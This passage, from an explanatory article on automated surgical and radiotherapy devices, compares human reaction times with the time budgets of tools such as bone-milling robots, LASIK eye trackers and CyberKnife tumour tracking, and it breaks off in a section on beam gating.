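# Automated surgical devices and human control when reaction time is too short

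## When is a person too slow to control a machine?

Automated surgical devices carry out part of an operation by themselves. Some mill bone along a planned path, some aim a biopsy needle, and some keep an instrument from crossing a boundary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot in 1993, a voice-controlled holder for the camera used in keyhole surgery. Most surgical robots still follow the surgeon's hands, but a few perform part of the operation alone while the surgeon watches.

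Patients and regulators rely on a person staying in control of a surgical device, which is possible only if the person has enough time to act. A surgeon who sees a cutter heading for an artery controls it only if they can stop it by hand before it arrives. Often they can, but sometimes the cutter reaches the artery before the surgeon's finger has begun to move, and then only a machine could have stopped it. The same time limit applies to saws, presses and robot arms in factories.

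### In, on and out of the loop

A control loop is closed when the machine measures the result of its action and adjusts the next one. The ARTAS iX, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, tracks each follicle and, according to its maker, corrects its aim when the patient moves. A person can also close the loop. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes this arrangement in robots that guide or steady the surgeon's hand. The surgeon watches the instrument and corrects it, so the loop includes the delays of the surgeon's eyes and hands.

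A human is in the loop when the machine does not act until a person commands or approves the action. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. The same machine can involve both kinds of control. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, describe the TSolution One, a robot that prepares bone for an artificial hip or knee. Its software drafts a plan from the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon is in the loop at this stage because the robot does not cut until the surgeon has approved the plan. Once the robot starts milling, the surgeon is on the loop, watching the monitor and the cutting tool.

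"Out of the loop" means that no person can stop or correct the action. One example is a robot that performs a whole operation with no surgeon present, which *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) described as science fiction. A more ordinary example is a surgeon who stands beside the machine and watches it attentively, but cannot respond to an event that begins and ends within a few hundred milliseconds. The surgeon is out of the loop for that event, even if job titles and consent forms say the surgeon is on the loop.

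Latency is the delay between an event and the machine's response to it. In telesurgery, where the surgeon operates a distant robot over a network, it includes the time pictures and commands take to travel. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* (Labunskas, Dambrauskas and colleagues, 2026) gives the generally accepted upper limit for most telesurgical procedures as 100 to 200 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). Complex keyhole surgery can suffer at 100 ms, while surgeons who steer instruments through blood vessels may cope with 400 ms. Encoding and decoding the signal alone takes about 70 ms.

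The last pair of terms, "automatic" and "autonomous", causes the most confusion. An automatic machine carries out a fixed response to a defined condition, while an autonomous one chooses among actions in conditions that were not fully specified in advance. A robotic waterjet that removes prostate tissue along a finished treatment map is automatic; a robot that laid out a new row of stitches because the tissue had shifted would be autonomous. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish the two by their ability to plan. An automatic system can make small adjustments to its settings and behaves predictably, but it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system can cope with large changes because it can plan its task again. If anything, the automatic machine is the faster of the two, because its designer chose the response in advance.

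### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which anyone or anything can still prevent the harm. The simplest case is a tool moving towards something it must not touch. If *d* is the distance it may still travel and *v* is its speed, the budget is *d*/*v*, and control is possible only if

*d* / *v* > *t*(sense) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(stop)

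For a human supervisor, sensing is the time it takes to notice the danger, deciding is the time to choose a response, and acting is the time to move a finger or foot. Stopping is the time the machine takes to come to a standstill after the supervisor presses the button. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* similarly divides reaction time into a human part and a technical part, which lasts until the vehicle starts to carry out the driver's command.

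If a tool is 2 mm from a blood vessel and moving towards it at 10 mm/s, a person has 2/10, or 0.2 seconds, to stop it. A healthy adult who is waiting for a flash of light and only has to press a button takes slightly longer than that on average, so the tool would reach the vessel before the button was pressed. At 1 mm/s, the person would have 2 seconds, and most attentive people could see the problem, decide what to do and stop the tool with time to spare.

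The formula errs slightly on the safe side because it assumes the tool moves at full speed until it stops. A tool that slows steadily covers only half that distance while braking. For example, if it needs 0.1 seconds to stop from 10 mm/s, it moves 0.5 mm, but the formula allows for 1 mm.

The formula also gives the tool's speed limit. With 2 mm to spare and a supervisor and machine that together need half a second to respond, the limit is 4 mm/s. When a person is too slow for a machine, the designer can sometimes slow the machine instead of removing the person, an option easily overlooked in discussions of automation. The designer can also keep the tool further from the vessel, fit a sensor that detects the danger earlier, or install a better brake. Latency reduces the time available. In the 10 mm/s example, a telesurgery link with a 100 ms delay uses up half the time budget before counting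 the surgeon's reaction time.

Slowing the tool makes the operation longer, and it does not help with some hazards. The speed in the formula is the speed at which tool and tissue approach each other. If the tissue moves toward the tool, because an eye turns or a heart beats, the designer cannot set that speed, and a slower tool gives the surgeon no extra time. In such cases, the argument for automatic action is hard to avoid.

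### How fast people react

Psychologists distinguish a simple reaction, in which a person gives one known response to one known signal, from a choice reaction, in which the person must first work out which response is right.

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues measured simple reactions to light in 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand. Each person pressed a mouse button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on the left or right of a screen, 120 times in all. The mean reaction time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the delays of the screen and mouse. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age. The researchers subtracted the time people needed to tap a finger and estimated that detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 ms of the total.

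Average reaction time is a poor basis for a safety design, because a person given only their average time to respond will be too slow roughly half the time. In this test, an individual's reaction times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 40 ms. People also failed to respond to about 3% of the flashes within the one second allowed, even with nothing else to attend to.

People usually react a little faster to sound and touch than to sight. Labunskas and colleagues asked 89 volunteers to move a guidewire, the thin wire that surgeons steer through blood vessels, as soon as they saw lamps light up, heard a beep or felt the wire move. Average times for the three age groups, youngest to oldest, were 221, 274 and 298 ms for light, 192, 244 and 251 ms for sound, and 215, 258 and 279 ms for touch. Combining light and touch brought the overall average down to 227 ms, 40 ms quicker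 than light alone. The results favouring touch deserve some caution because some of the researchers work for the company that makes the Sentante surgical robot, which offers touch feedback, and the test device was a portable version of its touch system. Two other studies also found slower responses to light. Healthy participants in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* averaged 250 ms for light and 211 ms for sound. In *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load*, where the touch signal was a mild electrical pulse, the medians were 360 ms for light and 329 ms for touch. A better alarm can therefore save a supervisor some 30 or 40 ms, which is useful but rarely enough to make an impossible task feasible.

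People react much more slowly when they have to choose between responses. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, gave nearly the same New Zealand sample a second test on the same day. People pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The mean reaction time rose by 319 ms to 550 ms. The youngest group averaged 472 ms and the oldest 590 ms, and about 6.5% of responses were wrong. Part of the increase comes from telling similar letters apart, not from choosing between two buttons. A surgeon who supervises a robot faces both difficulties, having to judge whether a dark patch is a vessel or a shadow and decide whether the robot should stop, back out or carry on.

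The way choice time grows with the number of options follows a regularity that psychologists call Hick's law. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives it in two forms:

*T* = *a* · log(*N* + 1)

*T* = *T*₀ + *a* · log(*N*)

Here *T* is the mean reaction time, *N* is the number of alternatives, and *a* is a constant that researchers fit to the data. *T*₀ is the time that does not depend on the choice, such as sensory delay and muscle movement. In the second form, every doubling of the alternatives adds the same amount of time, so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces the original data to experiments that Merkel published in 1885, in which people rested ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger assigned to the numeral they saw. Hick later added the 1 in the first form because he counted "no signal"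 as one more possibility.

Hick's law does not always hold. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of options stopped affecting reaction time after enough training. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van ‘t Wout (2017) noted that when there are few options, each one comes up more often and more recently. Holding frequency and recency constant for some of the signals shrank the effect of the number of options by about two-thirds. A surgeon's well-practised responses may therefore slow down much less as options are added. This does not apply to a rare machine failure, which is neither frequent nor recent and which few people will have practised for.

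Surprise adds the largest delay, and the useful figures come from driving. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, 2016) restates the estimates from a much-cited review by Green: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to brake for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise such as something suddenly cutting into the driver's path. *Evaluation of Driver’s Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator* (Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová, 2022) reports a shorter delay. Its 30 drivers braked after 0.73 seconds on average when an animal unexpectedly ran out from behind a tree, but they were about 22 years old, concentrating, and aware that they were in an experiment. The delay for an unexpected event is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two. It also doesn't carry over directly to surgery, because a driver has to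 move a foot between pedals, while a surgeon may already have one resting on the control that stops the machine.

Despite that uncertainty, the figures are good enough to test the worked example. The distances below are how far the tool moves before the person responds, not including any movement while the machine stops.

| Task | Source | Time | Travel at 10 mm/s | Travel at 1 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
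| Press a button at a flash | Woods and colleagues | 0.23 s | 2.3 mm | 0.23 mm |
| Choose between two buttons | Woods and colleagues | 0.55 s | 5.5 mm | 0.55 mm |
| Brake for an unexpected animal in a simulator | Čulík and colleagues | 0.73 s | 7.3 mm | 0.73 mm |
| Brake for a surprise on the road | Markkula, after Green | 1.5 s | 15 mm | 1.5 mm |

With 2 mm available, the person is too late in every row at the higher speed and in time in every row at the lower one, though only narrowly in the last row. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* puts drivers' average reaction time at 1.25 to 1.5 seconds but gives 2.5 seconds as the usual assumption in road design, chosen to cover slower people and unexpected hazards. Under the same assumption, 1 mm/s would be too fast for a surgical tool, since it would travel 2.5 mm before the person reacted. The limit would be 0.8 mm/s, or lower once the machine's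 stopping time was included.

### Why laboratory figures are the best case

A simple reaction test leaves out nearly everything that makes supervision slow. *Utilization of peripheral nerve feedback at a preconscious level* explains that the participant knows the response in advance and has planned the movement before the signal arrives. The participant then only has to perceive the signal and release the movement. To obtain short times, Woods and colleagues used a large, high-contrast target, a gaming mouse whose button moved only 2 mm, a practice run, and a new signal every one to two seconds. Other large studies with less favourable equipment and procedures reported averages from 233 ms to almost 400 ms for the same kind of task.

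Excluding outliers can also make reaction times look better than they would be in practice. Labunskas and colleagues enrolled 105 people and excluded 16 whose times were far from their group's average, attributing these to lapses of concentration or technical faults. That makes sense for measuring physiology, but a hospital cannot exclude a surgeon's lapses of concentration. The volunteers were also not selected for being surgeons, and the researchers acknowledge that surgeons may react differently and that moving a wire on cue is a poor approximation of using a real robot's controls.

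Hazards in an operating room arise at unpredictable times, perhaps once in hundreds of procedures. The first sign may be ambiguous, and the surgeon may be looking at something else. Long stretches of uneventful watching are unlikely to help. It seems fair to treat about 0.2 seconds as a minimum reaction time that a human supervisor will hardly ever beat, and to expect real interventions to take several times as long. Training and vigilance can't put a person back in control when a hazard leaves less time than that minimum. If it leaves five seconds, slow reactions are not a good argument for taking the decision away from the surgeon. Between those values, the answer depends on how the task is presented, and a designer would have to measure it with real users.

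### Scales of surgical autonomy

The published scales of robot autonomy do not show which machines a person can supervise, because they measure something else. Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known scale in a 2017 editorial, modeling it on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues later adapted it into the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) and used it to classify the robots that the FDA had cleared, most of which were at level 1.

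| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands, as in remote operation | No robotic equipment at all |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or supports while the surgeon keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot may filter tremor or constrain motion |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot performs it | The robot runs preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects |
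| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient, then carries out the approved one |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | The robot plans and operates without approval |

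LASR sorts robots by whether the surgeon or the machine generates the options, selects among them, executes the choice and monitors the result. The same four functions appear in IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment that Nagy and Haidegger (2022) summarise in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. Neither scale's grade depends on how quickly the work has to be done.

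Different authors also assign different levels to the same device. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, a robot that copies the movements of the surgeon's hands, at level 0, while LASR puts it at level 1. Robotic bone milling is at level 3 in LASR but at level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026. *Surgery 4.0* also puts the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4, although a supervisor has much less time to react when an eye can turn at any moment than when a robot is milling a thigh bone.

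Very fast automatic action also occurs at the bottom of the scale. Tremor filtering removes the shake from a surgeon's hand movements as they happen, too quickly for anyone to approve each correction. LASR classifies it as level 1, the lowest level a robot can have, because the surgeon still directs every movement. A level 5 robot, by contrast, could in principle work slowly enough for a bystander to switch it off.

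Lee and colleagues acknowledge that levels of autonomy do not capture all of the risk, which depends on the procedure. The levels do not account for speed, which matters most where their definitions rely on supervision. At level 2, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the robot sews while the surgeon "monitors and intervenes as needed". If the needle is 2 mm from a vessel and moving towards it at 1 mm/s, the surgeon has 2 seconds to intervene. At 10 mm/s the level of autonomy is the same, but the surgeon has only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to react and stop the needle.

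## How does laser eye surgery keep up with a moving eye?

The eye moves during laser surgery, and the device's designer cannot slow it down. The patient is awake and tries to look at a light, but nobody can hold an eye perfectly still. In LASIK, the most common form of the surgery, the surgeon cuts a thin flap in the cornea (the clear front surface of the eye), folds it back and reshapes the tissue underneath with an excimer laser, which fires short pulses of ultraviolet light. Each pulse removes a tiny amount of tissue, and the surgeon cannot replace tissue removed by a misplaced pulse. A typical treatment takes several thousand pulses and lasts about ten seconds.

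### From the plan to the pulse

The surgeon plans the treatment first. With Alcon's WaveLight EX500, the surgeon can do this on a notebook computer outside the operating area, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). The software uses measurements of the patient's eye to work out a pattern of pulses that will reshape the cornea. Each pulse is about 0.95 mm across, and the laser fires 500 of them a second. The EX500 has the most recent approval, from March 2025, on the FDA's list of LASIK lasers. The next two on the list, Zeiss's MEL 90 and Bausch + Lomb's TENEO 317, fire at the same rate. The TENEO's pattern is preprogrammed, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023), and the laser only shifts and turns it during treatment to follow the eye, which makes the machine automatic rather than autonomous.

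The laser has to locate the eye before it can follow it. CRSToday's *The Bausch & Lomb Technolas® 217A Laser* describes the usual method, in which infrared light makes the pupil show up as a black disc against a pale iris and a video camera films the disc as it moves. Software then finds the disc's centre. D. de Ortueta, a German surgeon and a consultant to the manufacturer Schwind, explains one way of doing this in CRSToday Europe's *Laser Frequency With the Schwind Eye Tracker*. The software draws tangents along the pupil's edge and a perpendicular from each point of contact. The perpendiculars cross at the centre, and the method works even when an instrument hides part of the pupil. The software also scores each result from 0 to 255 and rejects anything below 120.

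Small motor-driven mirrors then aim the beam at the next planned spot, shifted by however far the pupil has moved, and the laser fires. Some systems check the eye's position again just before firing. The EX500 takes another image to confirm it, according to Abdelmotaal, Mostafa and colleagues (2025) in *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis*.

If the eye moves too far, the laser stops by itself. Schwind's ESIRIS pauses when the pupil is more than 1.5 mm from where it should be. The Technolas 217, an older Bausch & Lomb laser, has the same limit and two others, according to the Hong Kong surgeon John Chang in CRSToday Europe's *Active Rotational Eye Tracker Corrects for Intraoperative Rotation*. It also pauses when the eye moves up or down by more than 0.5 mm, and when the eye moves sideways faster than 0.024 mm per millisecond, because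 the mirrors can't reliably keep up. Nidek's EC-5000 stops only when the eye has been more than 0.5 mm off centre for longer than a set time, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Eye tracker laser monitors position undilated pupil*.

Pausing works well here because an excimer laser has a good safe state, a condition it can enter at any moment without causing harm. A laser that isn't firing removes no tissue, and it can later resume the pattern where it stopped. Among the 2,435 eyes that Abdelmotaal and colleagues studied, the typical treatment had no breaks, and the most interrupted one had eight. Pausing still carries some risk. The FDA's summary for the EX500 lists "treatment interruption" among the possible complications, presumably because an unfinished pattern leaves the cornea in an unplanned shape.

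The surgeon holds down a foot pedal throughout the treatment. On the ESIRIS, pressing the pedal starts the treatment and lifting the foot stops it. If the laser pauses automatically and the surgeon keeps the pedal down, it resumes as soon as the patient looks back at the light, without the surgeon having to confirm.

### Where the milliseconds go

The tracker's latency is the time from the moment the camera captures the eye to the moment the pulse hits it:

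*t*(latency) = *t*(camera) + *t*(processing) + *t*(mirrors) + *t*(trigger)

The camera's share of the delay depends on its frame rate. The Technolas 217 takes 240 frames a second, or one every 4.2 ms, while the TENEO 317 takes 1,740, or one every 0.6 ms. Chang gives 2.4 ms for the Technolas's mirrors and less than 6.6 ms for the whole system. The camera and mirror times alone add up to 6.6 ms, so Chang's total leaves no separate allowance for processing the image or triggering the laser. Triggering plausibly adds a few tenths of a millisecond at most. Processing could add more, but manufacturers rarely publish that figure separately.

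Published totals for other systems are similar. In CRSToday Europe's *The Wavelight Allegretto Eye-Q Eye Tracker*, the Dublin surgeon Arthur Cummings gives 6 to 8 ms for the Allegretto Eye-Q, a predecessor of the EX500. In CRSToday Europe's *The Oculign*, Dan Reinstein, a London surgeon and consultant to Zeiss, gives 2 to 8 ms for the MEL 80, depending on how far the mirrors have to move. The newest figures are lower. Precitec's *Precise high-speed eye movement compensation for refractive surgery* advertises a latency below 2 ms for a tracker sold as a component for such lasers.

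| System | Camera rate | Latency | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technolas 217 | 240 Hz | under 6.6 ms | Chang, a user of the system |
| ESIRIS | 330 Hz | over 6 ms | de Ortueta, a consultant to the maker |
| Allegretto Eye-Q | 400 Hz | 6–8 ms | Cummings, a user of the system |
| MEL 80 | 250 Hz | 2–8 ms, about 6 ms on average | Reinstein, a consultant to the maker |
| WaveLight EX500 | 1,050 Hz type, synchronised with the laser at 500 Hz | as short as 2.5 ms | Abdelmotaal and colleagues, users of the system |
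| Precitec tracker | 1,350 Hz | under 2 ms | Precitec, the supplier |

All of these figures are best read as manufacturers' specifications, because even those from surgeons with no financial interest come with no description of any measurement.

Some makers also try to correct for the delay. Laser Components' *safety in up to 7 dimensions* describes a Schwind tracker that compensates for eye movement between the picture and the laser pulse. It calls this "latency-free" tracking. The tracker would have to predict where the eye is going, which is reasonable for a steady drift but impossible for a jump that starts after the last picture.

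### What a delay costs

The eye turns around a point roughly 13.5 mm behind the front of the cornea. One degree of rotation therefore moves the cornea by

13.5 mm × π/180 ≈ 0.24 mm

Even a person who stares at a fixed point makes small, sudden jumps with the eyes, called saccades. The surgeon Brian Will, in *Locking On*, an introduction to eye trackers from 2000, gives 100 degrees a second as the speed of a typical one-degree jump. At that speed the cornea moves about 23.6 mm/s, or 0.024 mm per millisecond, which happens to be the Technolas 217's cut-off. With a latency of 7 ms, the pulse misses its target by

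23.6 mm/s × 0.007 s ≈ 0.17 mm

Reinstein's rule of thumb is that a pulse should land within a third of its own diameter. That allows an error of 0.32 mm for the EX500's spot and 0.23 mm for the 0.7 mm spot that the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* gives for the MEL 90. An error of 0.17 mm is within both limits, but with the smaller spot a latency of 10 ms would already be at the limit. Eyes can also move much faster than this. Abdelmotaal and colleagues cite a corneal speed of around 150 mm/s, at which even a 2.5 ms latency gives an error of 0.38 mm, more than either spot allows. The laser then has to pause because it can't follow the eye accurately enough.

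Without a tracker, the surgeon would have to lift a foot to stop the laser when the eye jumps. A quick response takes about 250 ms, close to the average for pressing a button at an expected flash. In that time a laser delivers 100 pulses if it fires 400 a second, or 125 if it fires 500. Ophthalmology Management's *Zeiss MEL 90 excimer laser wins FDA approval* reports Zeiss's own data that the MEL 90 can correct one dioptre of short sight in as little as 1.3 seconds, which is 650 pulses at 500 a second. So 125 pulses are nearly a fifth of the treatment for one dioptre. This fraction only gives an idea of the scale. The patient's prescription would not be wrong by that amount, because the pulses would still be spread over the cornea, but shifted.

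A one-degree jump is also over within a few hundredths of a second, long before the surgeon's foot moves. Will reports that jumps in 554 eyes during surgery ranged from 0.04 to 1.16 mm, with an average of 0.35 mm. Without a tracker, an average jump would put every pulse 0.35 mm off target until the eye came back.

### Does the tracker have to be that fast?

NASA's *The Right Track for Vision Correction* (2003) claims that LADARVision, a laser with a tracker that grew out of research on docking spacecraft, can keep up with a moving eye. It says that a tracker needs to take at least 1,000 readings a second and that LADARVision's takes 4,000. The article largely repeats the manufacturer's case, so it isn't much evidence on its own. Two studies give better evidence, though they seem at first to conflict.

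Arba-Mosquera and Aslanides (2012), in *Analysis of the effects of Eye-Tracker performance on the pulse positioning errors*, built a mathematical model of how far laser pulses land from their intended positions. It combined eye movements, from tiny tremors to large jumps, with the tracker's picture rate and latency, the mirrors' positioning time, the laser's firing rate and the trigger delay. In the model, cameras slower than 100 pictures a second led to errors above 1.5 mm. Tracker latencies of up to about 15 ms led to errors of up to 3.5 mm, and mirror delays of up to about 9 ms led to errors of up to 2 mm. Trigger delays of up to 0.3 ms had little or no effect. Errors roughly doubled when the laser fired faster than the camera took pictures.

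These numbers describe extreme cases, though they are alarming for a treatment zone only a few millimetres wide. To shift 3.5 mm in 15 ms, the cornea would have to move at over 230 mm/s, or nearly 1,000 degrees a second with the same 13.5 mm radius. That is ten times the speed of the small jump in the worked example. It would take the pupil past the usual 1.5 mm limit in about 6 ms, so a real laser would pause almost at once. Arba-Mosquera and Aslanides note that single-pulse errors are much larger than the off-centre errors doctors see in treated patients, because eye movements are close to random. Pulses that miss in opposite directions partly cancel out.

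For *Surgeon offsets and dynamic eye movements in laser refractive surgery* (2005), Porter, Yoon and colleagues put a camera into the laser's optical path and recorded 10 eyes during LASIK, taking one picture for each pulse at 50 pulses a second. The pupil's edge became hard to see as the laser roughened the cornea, so they tracked pen marks on a damp pad stuck to the eye. They then calculated how the movement's power, which grows with the square of the distance moved, was spread across frequencies. On average, 95% of the power was at or below 1.4 Hz for sideways movement and 0.6 Hz for up-and-down movement. More than 99% was below 5.1 Hz. Most of the movement was slow drift, and they concluded that a tracker with a bandwidth of 1.4 Hz, taking only 15 to 30 pictures a second, could correct most of it.

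Saving milliseconds is pointless when the eye drifts slowly. If an eye sways 0.1 mm to either side once a second, its top speed is about 0.6 mm/s. In 7 ms it moves 0.004 mm, far too little to matter for a pulse nearly 1 mm wide.

The result is weaker evidence about jumps. A jump that lasts a few hundredths of a second adds very little to the total power over a whole treatment, but the pulses fired during it still miss. Fifty pictures a second are also too few to show movement at frequencies above 25 Hz. The study covered only ten eyes and one surgeon. Bausch & Lomb, which made the laser, helped fund the work and employed one of the researchers. Its tracker took 120 readings a second when a competitor advertised 4,000, so the company stood to benefit from a finding that 30 was enough. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and the basic finding of slow drift fits with what is known about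 people trying to look steadily at a target.

Even Porter's slow tracker would be faster than a surgeon. A simple control loop with a bandwidth of 1.4 Hz closes about two-thirds of a gap in 0.11 seconds, half the time a person needs to press a button. A surgeon would have to steer the beam by tenths of a millimetre, over and over, which is much harder than pressing a button. Porter's data therefore support automatic tracking, but not tracking at millisecond speeds.

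LASIK can succeed without millisecond tracking, and surgeons performed it before good trackers existed. Cummings, who started in 1993, recalls that his results were better with the early trackers switched off. Porter and colleagues cite early comparisons in which patients treated with and without a tracker ended up with similar prescriptions, although the tracked eyes had a smaller increase in optical errors that glasses cannot correct. There is a stronger case that the tracker needs a latency of a few milliseconds, or a very quick automatic pause, if each pulse has to land where the plan puts it even when the eye jumps. This matters most for small spots and irregular, customised patterns.

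The tracker needs to be fast partly because the laser is fast. Porter's laser fired 50 times a second, and current ones fire 500. In Arba-Mosquera and Aslanides's model, firing faster than the camera doubles the errors. If that holds, a manufacturer who speeds up the laser to shorten the treatment also has to speed up the tracker.

### What the surgeon still decides

The largest error that Porter and colleagues found came from the surgeon, who has to line up the laser with the pupil and lock the tracker on before the treatment. In 17 eyes, the surgeon was off by 0.21 mm on average. That is more than the 0.17 mm error in the worked example, and it lasts for the whole treatment because the tracker preserves whatever offset it starts with. The eyes' movement around their average position was smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 mm. Porter and colleagues estimated that an offset as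 large as the surgeon's would cancel about half of a customised treatment's correction of the subtler optical errors. They didn't know whether other surgeons would do better.

A good tracker can even make alignment worse, because surgeons may trust the machine and get lazy about it, Cummings warns. The tracker follows the pupil, which lies deeper in the eye than the tissue that the laser is removing. If the patient's head is at the wrong angle, the system tracks the pupil perfectly but treats the wrong part of the cornea. The review *Centration axis in refractive surgery* likewise concludes that active tracking alone cannot ensure good centring. A tracker that follows the pupil can also miss rotation, since the pupil's centre may stay in place while the eye twists around it, as *Excimer Laser Surgery* points out. Cummings cites a calculation that treating two dioptres of astigmatism 10 degrees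 off axis leaves about 0.7 dioptres uncorrected. Newer systems such as the TENEO 317 track rotation too.

Surgeons also use judgement to decide where to centre the treatment. Most surgeons in 2000 used the middle of the pupil, according to Will, while some preferred the patient's line of sight, and in many eyes the two differ. Chang checks the centring again halfway through and occasionally adjusts it. The surgeon also plans the treatment and decides whether to operate at all, since a thin cornea or severe dry eyes can rule it out. Surgeons have seconds or minutes for these decisions, and making them in milliseconds would not improve them.

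The surgeon still controls the start and the abort, both with the pedal. Unlike an emergency stop, which someone has to press to halt a machine, the pedal has to be held down for the laser to fire. The surgeon is in the loop for the start of the treatment and on the loop while it runs, but out of the loop for any single pulse, since the next one comes 2 ms later.

The pedal is useful against problems that last, provided the surgeon notices them. Will mentions that blood at the edge of the flap or an instrument in the field can fool a tracker, and a tracker that has locked on to the wrong thing may not pause by itself. A surgeon who takes a full second to see the problem and lift the foot lets through 500 pulses, about a tenth of a ten-second treatment. Such tracking failures seem to be rare. Of the 2,582 patients who entered Abdelmotaal's study, the researchers excluded 11 for a group of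 reasons that included tracking failure, flap complications and surgeons asking to turn the tracker off.

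## Which other treatments depend on a machine to follow the body or stop in time?

Radiotherapy for tumours in the chest and abdomen has the same difficulty as laser eye surgery, because the target moves and nobody can hold it still. A tumour moves more slowly with breathing than an eye does when it jumps, but the machines that follow the tumour take at least ten times as long to respond as an eye tracker. Skull drilling has a different problem, because the drill advances slowly until the bone gives way and then has to stop before the surgeon can react.

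### Following a tumour that moves with breathing

Radiation that kills a tumour also damages healthy tissue. When breathing moves a tumour, one way to deal with it is to treat the whole region the tumour moves through, plus a margin for error. *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data* cites a study of 24 lung cancer patients without tracking, for whom the researchers proposed margins of 6.8 mm from head to foot, 4.4 mm from side to side and 4.7 mm from front to back. Healthy tissue inside those margins gets much of the dose meant for the tumour.

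The CyberKnife, a radiation source mounted on a robot arm, moves the beam with the tumour instead, so the margin can be smaller and the patient can breathe freely. Its tracking system, Synchrony, combines camera and X-ray measurements. A stereo camera films three red LED markers on the patient's body 26 times a second, according to *A glimpse into the CyberKnife robotic radiosurgery system*. X-ray images show where the tumour is, usually with the help of small metal seeds that a doctor has implanted near it. Before each session the system measures the tumour's position at at least eight points, as *Development of system using beam's eye view images* explains, and software works out how that position depends on the markers. The relationship can be a straight line or a curve, and it can differ between breathing in and breathing out. During treatment the system takes new X-rays only every minute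 or two, according to *A dose perturbation tool for robotic radiosurgery*. In between, it calculates the tumour's position from the movement of the chest.

*An adaptive fuzzy prediction model for real time tumor tracking in radiotherapy* gives Synchrony's lag as about 115 to 192.5 ms. A person takes about 230 ms to press a button after a flash of light, so the machine isn't much faster. But a person couldn't keep re-aiming a beam in three dimensions, to within a few millimetres, for a whole session.

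Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show the tumour itself, but it isn't quicker. Yang, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time volumetric MRI-guided MLC tracking*, describe a system that locates the tumour on three-dimensional MRI with a latency of 148 ms. The system then moves the metal leaves that shape the beam, which takes more time. The researchers tested it on a moving dummy, using both regular motion and a recording of a patient's motion, so it is still unproven in treatment. *A Conditional Point Cloud Diffusion Model for Deformable Liver Motion Tracking* (2025) gives 500 ms as the ideal upper limit for taking an image and adapting the treatment to it.

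### Why the delay forces the machine to predict

Suppose that a tumour moves smoothly back and forth over 10 mm and takes 4 seconds for each breath. Its top speed, halfway along its path, is

π × 10 mm / 4 s ≈ 7.9 mm/s

With a lag of 192.5 ms, a beam aimed at the last measured position would be up to 1.5 mm behind. The software therefore has to aim at where the tumour is going to be. The simplest prediction assumes that the tumour will keep its current speed:

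predicted position = measured position + speed × lag

The table gives the largest aiming error for this example, assuming perfect measurements. The last column shows the error if the patient coughs and the tumour reverses at top speed just after the last measurement.

| Lag | No prediction | Straight-line prediction | Straight-line prediction, sudden reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 ms (Synchrony, shortest) | 0.9 mm | 0.1 mm | 1.8 mm |
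| 148 ms (MRI, imaging only) | 1.2 mm | 0.1 mm | 2.3 mm |
| 192.5 ms (Synchrony, longest) | 1.5 mm | 0.2 mm | 3.0 mm |
| 500 ms (proposed upper limit) | 3.8 mm | 1.5 mm | 7.9 mm |

For regular breathing, even this crude method removes most of the error at Synchrony's lags. At a lag of 500 ms it leaves an error of 1.5 mm, because the tumour has time to slow down and reverse direction. Real systems can use better predictors, but they all rely on the motion in the next fraction of a second resembling the motion before it.

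Prediction also can't correct a wrong estimate of where the tumour is now. *An adaptive fuzzy prediction model* cites measurements from real treatments in which errors in the tumour position calculated from the chest markers had standard deviations of 1.9 mm from head to foot, 1.9 mm from side to side and 2.5 mm from front to back. In the example, Synchrony's lag causes smaller errors than these even without prediction, as long as breathing is regular. *Evaluation of tracking accuracy of the CyberKnife system* gives an accuracy of 2 mm or less during normal breathing. It makes more sense to read 2 mm as a typical error than as a limit, because if the measured errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation along any one axis.

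### Switching the beam off instead

Gating keeps the beam in one place and switches it on only while the tumour is in a chosen part of its path. The system just has to detect whether the tumour is there, not aim at it as it moves. If it fails to detect the tumour there, the beam stays off and does no harm.

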